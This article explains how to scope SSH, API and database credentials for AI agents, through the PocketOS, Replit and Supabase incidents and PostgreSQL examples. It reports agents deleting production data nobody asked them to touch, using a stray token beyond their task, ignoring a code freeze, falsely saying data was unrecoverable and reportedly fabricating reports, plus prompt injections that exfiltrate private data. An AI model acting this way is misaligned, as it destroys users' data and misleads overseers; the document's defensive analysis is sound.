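# What access to give an AI agent that holds SSH keys, API keys or database credentials in DevOps work

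## Credentials, permissions and AI agents in operations work

DevOps combines software development and operations. It includes writing and releasing new versions, monitoring the machines they run on and fixing what breaks. The people who do this work hold powerful credentials. A credential is a secret or signed document, such as an SSH key, an API key or a database password, that a computer system accepts as proof of the right to act. Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which can do very little of it without credentials. Someone has to decide how much access each credential gives and how to check its use.

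Suppose an online shop's checkout page has slowed from under a second to eight seconds, and an engineer asks an AI agent to find out why and fix it. The agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads the request and a list of tools, then proposes one command as text. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field in much the same way, as models that act for people by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop".

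In the shop, the agent might begin the loop by opening a session on the web server and listing the running processes. The processor is nearly idle, but the application's log shows each checkout request waiting seven seconds for the database. The agent connects to the database, lists the running queries, and finds one that searches forty million past orders row by row because the table lacks an index (a sorted lookup structure) on the column it searches.

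So far the agent has only read data. It could now add the index, cancel the waiting queries, roll the application back to last week's version, or use the cloud provider's API to move the database to a bigger machine. These are all reasonable to try, but each changes a live system, and nobody could have known at the outset which one the job would need.

### What each credential opens

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote server. An SSH key has a private half, which stays with whoever logs in, and a public half, which an administrator lists under an account on the server. Anyone who can use the private half can open a shell and run any command that the account is allowed to run. Unless the administrator adds restrictions, the key never expires and gives access to far more than the log files. If the account can run commands as the system's administrator, the key gives control of the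 whole machine.

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and it gives access to whatever the provider attached to it, which can be a great deal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent connected to GitHub with an older type of token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that its user can reach, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. The deletion at PocketOS, the first case below, also depended on an API token that could delete production data.

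A database login gives an agent whatever rights its role was granted, which may range from reading a few tables to changing all of them. ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user* describes an agent as just another login to the database, either its own or the application's, "which is usually worse". The application's login is worse because it can normally write wherever the application writes. Even a minor repair can require broad rights. In PostgreSQL, an agent that adds an index to a table needs the rights of the table's owner, which also allow it to delete the table.

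One credential can also give an agent access to others. A web application needs a password to log in to its database, and that password is often stored in a configuration file on the web server, where an agent with a shell may be able to read it. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for every operation an agent can bring about, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. The blast radius of a credential, meaning everything that one wrong action with it could damage, can therefore extend well past the system that issued it. Several AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems. In *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, the database blogger way0utwest (2026) likens those agents to ordinary human hackers who find or guess credentials and use them.

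### Least privilege, and why an agent makes it harder

The standard rule for how much access to grant is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Another of the eight principles is to deny access unless a rule permits it. Coding agents, by contrast, routinely inherit the files, credentials and network access around them once installed, according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026).

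Few organisations achieve least privilege even without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. Most engineers never work out what access such a workflow needs, although they could do it in an afternoon by reading the script and listing its commands, then grant only the access those commands require.

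An AI agent composes its program as it goes, so whoever sets its permissions has to predict them from the request. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a phone app, whose developer declares the permissions it needs and whose code others can check against the declaration. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. This is manageable, since the agent can be allowed to open the issue and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes, and by then the agent may have read text from untrusted sources, which makes it a poor basis for the next prediction. A request like "Find out why and fix it" gives far less information for predicting permissions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*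 that agents' plans change with new facts, and that fixed, hand-written access rules soon stop fitting them.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well models guess which permissions a task needs. It used 600 written tasks from an invented company, each labelled with the minimum it needed out of 15 permissions, and tested classifiers on 100 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic, granted at least one unneeded permission on 42% of the tasks and withheld at least one needed permission on 11%. For a much smaller model that Noyan had trained for the purpose, the figures were 23% and 21%. Noyan had decided in advance that a model fit for real use should withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged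 over the permission types) of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. The right permissions for these tasks were also known beforehand, whereas those for the slow checkout are not known until the diagnosis is over.

Predicting which permissions each task needs still worked much better than granting them by department. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions that granting everything would expose. Adding the trained classifier raised this to 84.4%, though that figure also counts permissions the classifier wrongly removed.

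Asking the agent's own model what access it needs has the same problem. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and a terminal environment and had them list the files to read, write or execute. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models in this test withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not.

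An agent's permissions tend to widen because a missing one stops the work at once and somebody complains, while an extra one goes unnoticed until it causes harm. Microsoft's *Least Privilege for AI Agents* (2026) describes a common sequence in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team then grants wider access than it intended. The shop's request combines the same two jobs, "find out why" and "fix it".

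### Five questions that fix the scope of a permission

Permission scope is the set of operations, resources and environments that a credential allows, and how long it allows them. For an agent, scope also includes whose authority the agent is using. Production here means the live system that customers use, and staging means the copy on which engineers try changes first. For the slow checkout, a careful engineer might decide these five parts of the scope as follows.

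| Question | While the agent diagnoses | While it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations? | Read logs, list running queries | Add one index |
| Which resources? | The checkout server and the database's query statistics | The orders table |
| Which environment? | Production, where the fault shows | Staging, then production |
| For how long? | An hour | Until the index is built |
| On whose behalf? | The engineer who asked | The engineer who asked, once a colleague has reviewed the change |

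Permissions can be more specific than read and write access. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that proposing an infrastructure change and applying it should be separate permissions. The agent may write the change and run a trial plan, and the change then goes through the same review as a human colleague's.

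It is easy to overlook how long access lasts. Standing access is permission that remains after the task that needed it has ended, while a short-lived credential expires automatically within minutes or hours. Even a credential for one task may last too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a file for one step of a job, but an ordinary allowlist lets the agent access the file for the whole run.

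Thakker rules out letting an agent use a person's login, because the logs would not show whether the agent or the person took an action, and the agent would inherit all of the person's access. He would give every agent its own identity. When an agent works for one engineer, each request would also carry that engineer's identity, and the agent could do only what both are permitted to do.

A single grant has to supply all five answers. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) requires this in its test cases on security incidents, where one active record must cover the responder, asset, environment, action and period of validity, and no one may combine parts of several records into a permission. For example, an agent that may read in production and write in staging has no permission to write in production, even though "write" and "production" each appear in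 its grants.

### How harm arises

An agent may take actions that nobody asked for, even when its reasoning is sound. For example, an engineer who wants only a diagnosis of a slow checkout may find that the agent has also restarted the service or deleted old log files to free disk space.

An agent may also mistake which system it is acting on. Staging and production are alike by design, often down to the table names, and an agent usually has only a hostname or a variable to tell them apart. *SudoBench*, a set of 135 paired test scenarios, is based on the observation that current agent software does not give the model information about which users and environments have authorisation.

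The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in a file, a web page or a tool's output as an instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that any text a coding agent reads can have this effect, including source comments. Even the shop's server log could contain such text, because web servers commonly record strings sent by visitors' browsers, and visitors can put anything in those strings. Filtering out every outside instruction is not a solution, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, and that the agent could not learn to use the tool otherwise.

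Permissions that look harmless individually can also combine to cause harm when an agent is misdirected. Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Reading public text, reading private code and posting to a public page are all everyday permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats such combinations as the main weakness of reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time.

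### Why an instruction is not a permission

Writing in the agent's prompt that it must never change production is easy and gives some protection, because models mostly follow such instructions. But the model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the log lines and error messages. *AgentSecBench* (2026) distinguishes an access rule in the system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which is only one of the influences on the model's output, from an enforced rule, which changes which actions are possible.

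Suppose the agent tries to delete the orders table. The database will allow it if the agent holds the owner's login, regardless of what the prompt said. With a read-only login, the database instead returns an error, which the model reads next. It does so regardless of why the agent tried to delete the table, so the same restriction protects against overreach, a mistaken target and an injected instruction.

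Training has the same limit as prompting. Christodorescu and colleagues write that training a model never to do something gives a guarantee that holds only with some probability, which varies with the input. If a model follows a rule on 99% of the occasions when it might break it, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 200 occasions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker can raise the odds by searching for wording that makes the model break the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier distinguished safeguards that prevent mistakes from safeguards that protect, and saw little protective value in any that a user can deliberately bypass. By that distinction, an instruction in a prompt is a safeguard against mistakes.

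Enforcement does not distinguish proper use of a permission from misuse. Thakker says that neither short-lived credentials nor proxies that keep the secret away from the agent stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. For example, the login that adds the index can still delete the table. For actions within the grant, an operator has to rely on other safeguards, such as an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or an automatic check allows it, or a soft delete, which hides data for a set period so that it can be restored.

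## PocketOS: an API token that could delete production

Jer Crane's company PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to take bookings and payments and to keep track of their vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud company that rents out servers and storage. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working for PocketOS deleted the live database with one API call, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

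### The deletion and the recovery

Crane described the incident on X the next day, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes his post at length. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage that keeps its contents when a service restarts.

The agent needed an API token to delete a volume on Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. As Crane explains in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the token existed to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that customers point at a hosted service. The agent sent Railway's API a request containing the token, the operation volumeDelete and the ID of one volume. The token was valid, so Railway's software deleted the volume,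 which held the production database, along with the volume's backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane posted about it on Saturday, 25 April, and wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, also lists it under 24 April. Some outlets give the wrong date, including Cyber Security News, whose *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) has "Friday, April 25".

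PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data after about two days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Most of those two days passed before the restoration began. Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover anything.

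Railway's own account is a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. He adds that the API call also marked PocketOS's own backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy the engineers restored.

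### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In the reply that made the story famous, the agent wrote that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only", and that it had broken every principle it was given. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, calls this explanation "revealing" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*.

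The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. By the time Crane asked, the model's input probably included the staging task, its standing rules, the deletion request and a question that assumed it had made a mistake. A language model writes an explanation that fits its input, and could write much the same one whatever had caused the request. The reliable evidence is the deletion request itself, which Railway received and published.

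In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not literally cover the deletion. A rule in a prompt covers cases its author did not list only if the model applies it to them.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the agent really mistook a production volume for a staging one. Clearer labels might have helped only if it did, but a limit on the token would have prevented the deletion either way.

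### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab writes that the token involved was long-lived and account-scoped, which he calls "the maximum access possible", and that customers could have chosen narrower ones.

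Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab's claim that narrower tokens existed. A copy of its *Public API Reference* from August 2025, eight months before the incident, distinguished tokens for a single team from tokens that give access to everything in a person's account. The current version, *Public API*, lists three kinds of token that a customer can create, as well as OAuth, a standard by which a user approves an app's access on a consent screen.

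| Credential | What it reaches | Limit by operation |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | None beyond the owner's own rights |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | None that the customer can choose |
| Project token | One environment of one project | None that the customer can choose |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Three levels: viewer, member, admin |

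Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. The three OAuth levels in Railway's August 2026 guidance for AI agents limit access only coarsely. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API offered read-only access and was told that tokens inherit their user's access. Another customer later asked in the same thread for a read-only token to use with AI agents.

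So Crane was wrong to say that Railway could not limit tokens by environment or resource. But he was right that it could not limit them by operation. He needed that limit, because without it he could not create a token that only managed domains.

Abdelwahab also writes that "the right scope existed" and that the token-creation screen failed to make it obvious. It is doubtful that the right scope existed for a domain task. In the forum thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, seanbnu, a customer working in Cursor, reported that deployments worked but the command to add a custom domain failed. Another user, not a Railway employee, replied that the cause was probably a project token, because attaching a custom domain needs account-level permissions. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a second customer, jjao, had trouble with a workspace token and could continue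 after switching to an account token, as a reply had suggested.

If the forum user was right, anyone who tried to manage domains with a narrower token would have got an error and switched to a broader one. Even if a project token could have managed domains, it would have needed access to production, because the customers' domains point there. It would have protected the database only if Railway also blocked project tokens from calling volumeDelete.

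### Which controls would have saved the data

A token restricted to domain operations would have been enough to prevent the loss, because Railway's API would have rejected volumeDelete with an authorisation error. A token restricted to staging would also have prevented it, but could not have been used for production domains. Restricting the token to one workspace would have helped only if PocketOS kept its production database in a different one.

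Keeping the token out of files that the agent could read would also have been enough, as long as the agent could not find another credential. Railway's command-line tool stores a login session on the user's machine, and Railway's documentation lists a command in that tool that deletes volumes. A developer could therefore remove every token from the project's files and still leave the agent able to delete production. A credential broker, which holds the secret and makes the call for the agent, can prevent this if it is the only route to the system. Some agent software also automatically blocks searches for credentials.

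The agent could delete production data because a token that allowed it was on the disk, although nobody at PocketOS had decided to give the agent that power. Parkinson and colleagues would count the token as part of the agent's effective authority. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script. Giving the agent its own identity, as Thakker advises, would not have solved this, because the agent could still use somebody else's token, and its actions would then be logged under the token owner's name.

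PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but this didn't protect production because an account token works in both. Putting production in a different Railway account and keeping that account's tokens off any machine where an agent worked would have been enough to prevent the deletion.

A confirmation step is a less certain safeguard. Railway's dashboard requires confirmation before a person deletes a project, but the API deleted the volume immediately. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is weaker because an agent with API access can probably look up the name and send it. A text message would have stopped the deletion if the recipient had read it and refused.

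People also approve their own mistakes. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted eleven days before the PocketOS incident, describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used volumeDelete to delete the one that held the production data. The post mentions no AI agent. Someone who has already decided to delete a volume will probably click through a plain "are you sure?" prompt.

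Abdelwahab points out that requiring a person to confirm every change would stall deployment scripts, which rely on the API running a valid request immediately. Confirmation therefore has to be limited to the few operations that destroy something.

Soft delete would have made the loss reversible, though it would not have stopped the agent. Railway already offered it in the dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion. A Railway employee told antjanlaban that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". If the API had allowed the same 48 hours, PocketOS could have restored the volume itself on the Friday afternoon. The site would still have gone down, but probably only for minutes.

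Soft delete works only if somebody notices the deletion within the period and the credential that deleted the data cannot end the period early. PocketOS noticed at once. Railway's soft delete also protects only the volume as a whole. An agent that empties a table through a database login leaves the volume in place, so the 48-hour period never begins. In September 2026 a customer posted *Volume data loss* on the forum after finding the tables of a live database empty. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was healthy, that the cause lay in the database, and that there were no automatic snapshots to restore.

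Recent backups that the token could not delete would have let PocketOS restore most of the lost data. Its newest such backup was three months old, so three months of bookings were at risk. If PocketOS had exported the database every night to another provider, and kept that provider's credential away from the agent, it would have lost at most a day's bookings.

Railway had documented this weakness, although a customer had to look for it. Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway explains elsewhere that these backups protect against mistakes in the data, and that customers should export the database to protect against losing the volume. In Railway's older question-and-answer list, *Volume Backups*, the answer to how backups help someone who deletes the volume begins "It doesn't". PocketOS got its recent data back because Railway had copies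 that the token could not destroy, but Crane did not know he could count on them.

Cursor's own protections failed too. The company advertises guardrails that can block destructive commands, and it advises users to rely on human approval for privileged operations. Crane's account does not make clear whether PocketOS had set the agent to run commands without asking. If an approval prompt had appeared for this request, a reviewer would have seen a volumeDelete command with a long ID and no mention of production.

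### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour soft delete as the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* cites the PocketOS incident as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups, and that it would review how customers create tokens to make each token's level of access obvious.

He also recommends other ways to connect an agent. One is Railway's server for MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools). The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent's software then receives a short-lived token, and no token file stays on the disk. Abdelwahab claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but this is true at most for an agent that has no other way to reach Railway. An agent that can run terminal commands,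 as the PocketOS agent could, could ignore the MCP server and send its own request with any token it found.

In its guidance, Railway now tells AI agents to choose the narrowest token that will do the job and never to write a token into source code. This is again an instruction that a model may not follow. Customers still cannot choose which operations the tokens they create will allow, and *Backups* still carries its warning about wiped volumes. An agent that sent the same request with the same kind of token today could still take a company offline, but the company would have two days to reverse the deletion.

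### The token that the domain task needed

The token in the file allowed far more than its purpose required, as the five questions of permission scope show. Suppose an engineer at PocketOS wants to connect a new customer's web address. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* lists the operations for this: checking that the domain is available, adding it, reading its status, updating it and deleting it. To finish, the domain's owner has to create two DNS records (entries in the internet's address directory), which Railway then checks.

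| Question | What the task needed | What the token in the file allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations? | Check and add a custom domain, read its status | Every API action open to the account's owner |
| Which resources? | The one service behind the domain | Everything the owner could reach |
| Which environment? | Production | All of them |
| For how long? | An hour, renewed if the DNS check takes longer | Long-lived |
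| On whose behalf? | The engineer who asked for the domain | The account's owner, whoever sent the request |

The first row leaves out deletion on purpose. Crane's token was for both adding and removing domains, but the two jobs carry different risks. If an agent adds a wrong domain, somebody can remove it later, whereas removing the wrong one makes a customer's booking page unreachable until somebody adds it again. An engineer could request a second token for removing domains, which is the rarer job. Neither token would have given the agent access to the bookings themselves.

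The domain task also needed production access, so a rule that agents may never hold a production credential would have blocked it along with the deletion. The risk depends mostly on which operation a token allows and on which resource. A token that can add a domain to one production service is much less dangerous than one that can delete volumes in staging, where an agent may have the wrong ID.

The agent that caused the damage should have had neither of these tokens. It was working on a staging task unrelated to domains, so the answer to all five questions was that it needed nothing from this file.

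### How typical the case is

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, covers 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev collected the reports from incident databases, the security press and discussion threads, filtered and grouped them with Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

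PocketOS is one of their examples of deletion, a group that also includes wiped files, lost code histories and dismantled cloud resources. Deletions account for 65 of the 137 cases in the category they call real-world damage, more than any other group. They attribute most of the deletions to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step. In one of these reports, a user left Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alone for about 40 minutes and said that it deleted large parts of a Windows drive.

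The collection shows that PocketOS was not an isolated case, but it cannot show how often such incidents occur, because it includes only reported incidents and does not count the tasks that agents completed without harm. Companies also hide some failures, while widely read stories like Crane's, whose post drew more than 6.8 million views, get recorded. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from that December. Either wider use of agents or more reporting of what they did could explain the rise.

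The study's three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They write that PocketOS lost some recent data permanently, although both Crane and Railway had announced its recovery a month earlier. Cyera sells products for controlling what AI agents can do with company data, so it gains from making the danger look large.

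The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 53% of the organisations it surveyed had had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned the survey, so there is a similar conflict of interest. An organisation counts towards the 53% whether its agent opened one wrong file or deleted a database.

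## Replit and Supabase: database access, and what read-only does not prevent

The agent at PocketOS found its token by accident. Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit already had access to a live database and deleted its records after its user had told it to stop making changes. Replit's agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions, and Replit hosts the apps and their databases. A read-only login would have prevented the deletion, but an agent with such a login can still pass on what it reads. A demonstration that summer against Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, showed how an outsider can get private data out through an agent.

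### The deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who want to start software businesses. On 12 July 2025, he blogged about using Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that reproduces a press account, describes his project as a front end for a database of business contacts. He built it entirely on Replit and worked with the agent for nine days.

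Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing until he said so. He had also told it to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the production database anyway. He complained in the same thread that it constantly ignored code freezes, so he already had evidence that the instruction did not work.

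The database was small. Geeks Around Globe's blog post *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* gives the totals as 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Other reports round these figures.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgment. This is weak evidence of the cause, for the same reasons as the PocketOS agent's confession. More important in practice, the agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, and he seems to have believed it. The claim was false, because Replit did recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint.

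An owner who thinks the data is gone may start rebuilding and overwrite the copy that could have restored it. A person can check whether a backup exists in the hosting platform's controls. SFist also reports that Lemkin accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data, which is another reason to check the state of a database directly, in the database and its logs.

### What Replit changed

Replit originally gave each app a single database for both development and the live version, according to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. An agent with enough access to build the app could therefore delete its customers' records. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the chat. Enforcing it would have required removing the agent's write access to the database until the freeze ended.

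Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the deletion, according to Nolan (2025) in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. Within days Replit was testing separate development and production databases, and new apps got a development database by default, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* also promotes the company's checkpoints and rollback. Masad also announced work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without risking the code. How much such a mode protects the code depends on whether the software withholds the agent's editing tools or only tells the model not to use them.

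Separating the development and production databases leaves one route into production. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, and publishing the app applies any structural changes to the production database. If the agent deletes a column during development and the user publishes without noticing, production loses the column and its data. Publishing is therefore an approval step, and whoever publishes needs to see which columns and tables will be deleted.

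Publishing also doesn't copy grants, which are the database's records of who may do what. A developer who sets up a restricted login for an agent in the development database has to set it up again in production.

### A narrower grant in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database. Its accounts are called roles, and a new role cannot read or change an existing table until the table's owner or an administrator grants it permission. The online shop with the slow checkout can therefore give its agent its own role, with far fewer rights than the application has.

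Suppose the agent needs to see recent orders but not customers' names, addresses or emails. An administrator could run the following.

```sql
-- The agent's login, and a second role that owns its view
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE agent_view_owner NOLOGIN;

-- Columns: four of the columns in the orders table
GRANT SELECT (id, status, total, created_at)
  ON public.orders TO agent_view_owner;

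-- Rows: the last 30 days
ALTER TABLE public.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY recent_only ON public.orders
  FOR SELECT TO agent_view_owner
  USING (created_at > now() - interval '30 days');

-- The view, and the agent's only grants
CREATE SCHEMA agent_data AUTHORIZATION agent_view_owner;
CREATE VIEW agent_data.recent_orders AS
  SELECT id, status, total, created_at FROM public.orders;
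ALTER VIEW agent_data.recent_orders OWNER TO agent_view_owner;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent_data TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_data.recent_orders TO shop_agent;
```

A view is a stored query that a user can read like a table. The agent can read this one and nothing else in the example. If it queries customers' emails, PostgreSQL returns an error because the view has no such column. If it queries the orders table directly, PostgreSQL returns a permission error. Orders from last year don't appear in the view. A DELETE also fails, because nobody has granted the agent the right to delete.

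Row-level security hides the older orders. It attaches a condition to a table, and PostgreSQL applies that condition to every query from the roles it covers. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass row-level security, and a table's owner normally does too. An agent that logs in with the owner's credentials would therefore normally see every row.

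The example needs its second role because a PostgreSQL view normally reads the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner. If the owner of the orders table also owned the view, the 30-day limit would never apply. Since version 15, an administrator can instead make a view use the caller's rights, an option that Tessl's guide to row-level security covers. The agent would then need its own grants on the orders table, though.

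Before anyone runs this on a live shop, the administrator should check whether the application needs a policy of its own. Once row-level security is on, a role without a policy sees no rows unless it is exempt, so the checkout could stop working. The administrator should also check which functions the agent can call. By default, any role can call a new PostgreSQL function, and a function can run with its author's rights, so one that deletes old orders might let the agent delete them too.

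Configuring the role settles most of the five questions of permission scope, including which rows and columns the agent may read. To limit duration, PostgreSQL can set an expiry time on the role's password, which blocks new logins after that time but does not end open sessions.

### Heavy queries and read replicas

An agent with read-only access can still slow down a shop. The query that searched forty million orders row by row only read data, and an agent exploring a database may well write another like it. A time limit on queries helps with accidents, but in PostgreSQL the agent can change that limit in its own session.

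A read replica is a second server that continuously copies the first and answers queries. If the agent connects only to the replica, a bad query slows the replica, but customers can still check out on the main server. This kind of replica also cannot accept writes, whatever the session's settings, as The Build explains in its guide to PostgreSQL settings.

The replica holds the same private data as the main server, so the agent needs the same restricted role there. It also doesn't show which queries are running on the main server, and the agent in the shop found the fault by looking at those. A careful operator might have the agent run exploratory queries on the replica and let it read only the query statistics on the main server.

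### Why a read-only setting is not a boundary

PostgreSQL's default_transaction_read_only setting looks like an easier option than creating roles and views. When it is on, each new transaction (a group of commands that succeeds or fails as a whole) starts in a mode that rejects inserts, updates, deletions and changes to the database's structure. A developer could keep using the application's login and turn the setting on whenever the agent connects.

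An agent can turn off PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting, because it is only a default that a session can override with an ordinary SQL command, as PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* documents. PostgreSQLCO.NF's *default_transaction_read_only* describes the setting as useful against one's own accidents and "not really a security setting". An agent that gets an error about a read-only transaction may treat it as another fault to fix, much as the PocketOS agent did with its credential mismatch.

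The agent cannot, however, grant itself a missing permission. Only the table's owner, an administrator or someone they have given the right to do so can grant permission to delete. If the shop's agent switched its session to read-write and sent a DELETE without that permission, PostgreSQL would still refuse it.

PostgreSQL's developers have debated whether to add a read-only mode that a session cannot turn off. Arye (2025) proposed one in *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, arguing that people usually control how a connection starts, while the AI sometimes controls the SQL that follows. He considered separate roles cumbersome and wrote that people often want to use a role they already have. Bruce Momjian, another developer in Arye's thread, agreed that MCP had created a clear demand for such a mode.

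Eisentraut (2026) objected that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system" and that the two should stay separate. Andres Freund disagreed, though his examples were about putting a whole server into read-only mode before planned maintenance. Greg Sabino Mullane, quoted in Fennema-Nio (2026), saw no need for a lock on individual connections because roles and permissions are already enough to restrict an untrusted agent.

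Mullane's view seems right for an agent with its own identity. A lock would mainly help people who let the agent use an existing login, and the agent could still read everything that login can read. Such locks are already available from add-ons or hosting companies. pgEdge documents an extension that reapplies its restriction at every statement, and Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a similar feature.

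Some connectors enforce read-only access in their own code, which is weaker than restricting the login's permissions in the database. Anthropic had published a read-only PostgreSQL connector as a reference implementation, and Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in it that let an agent run arbitrary SQL. Such a flaw cannot give the connector write access if its database login has no write permission.

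### The Supabase demonstration

In a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, a developer asks an agent in the Cursor editor to list the latest support tickets. The agent is connected to a Supabase database through Supabase's MCP server. One ticket comes from an attacker posing as a customer and contains text meant for the agent. The agent treats the text as an instruction and copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the attacker reads them.

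Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, calls this an example of his "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An outsider uses the untrusted text to make the agent send out the private data, so removing any of the three prevents the leak. Willison adds that most such attacks depend on a user combining several connectors, whereas Supabase's supplied all three elements by itself, as GitHub's had in the attack that Parkinson and colleagues recount.

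The database in the demonstration had row-level security turned on, but this made no difference because the agent connected as `service_role`, which bypasses it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because PostgreSQL exempts some roles from its row-level security policies by design.

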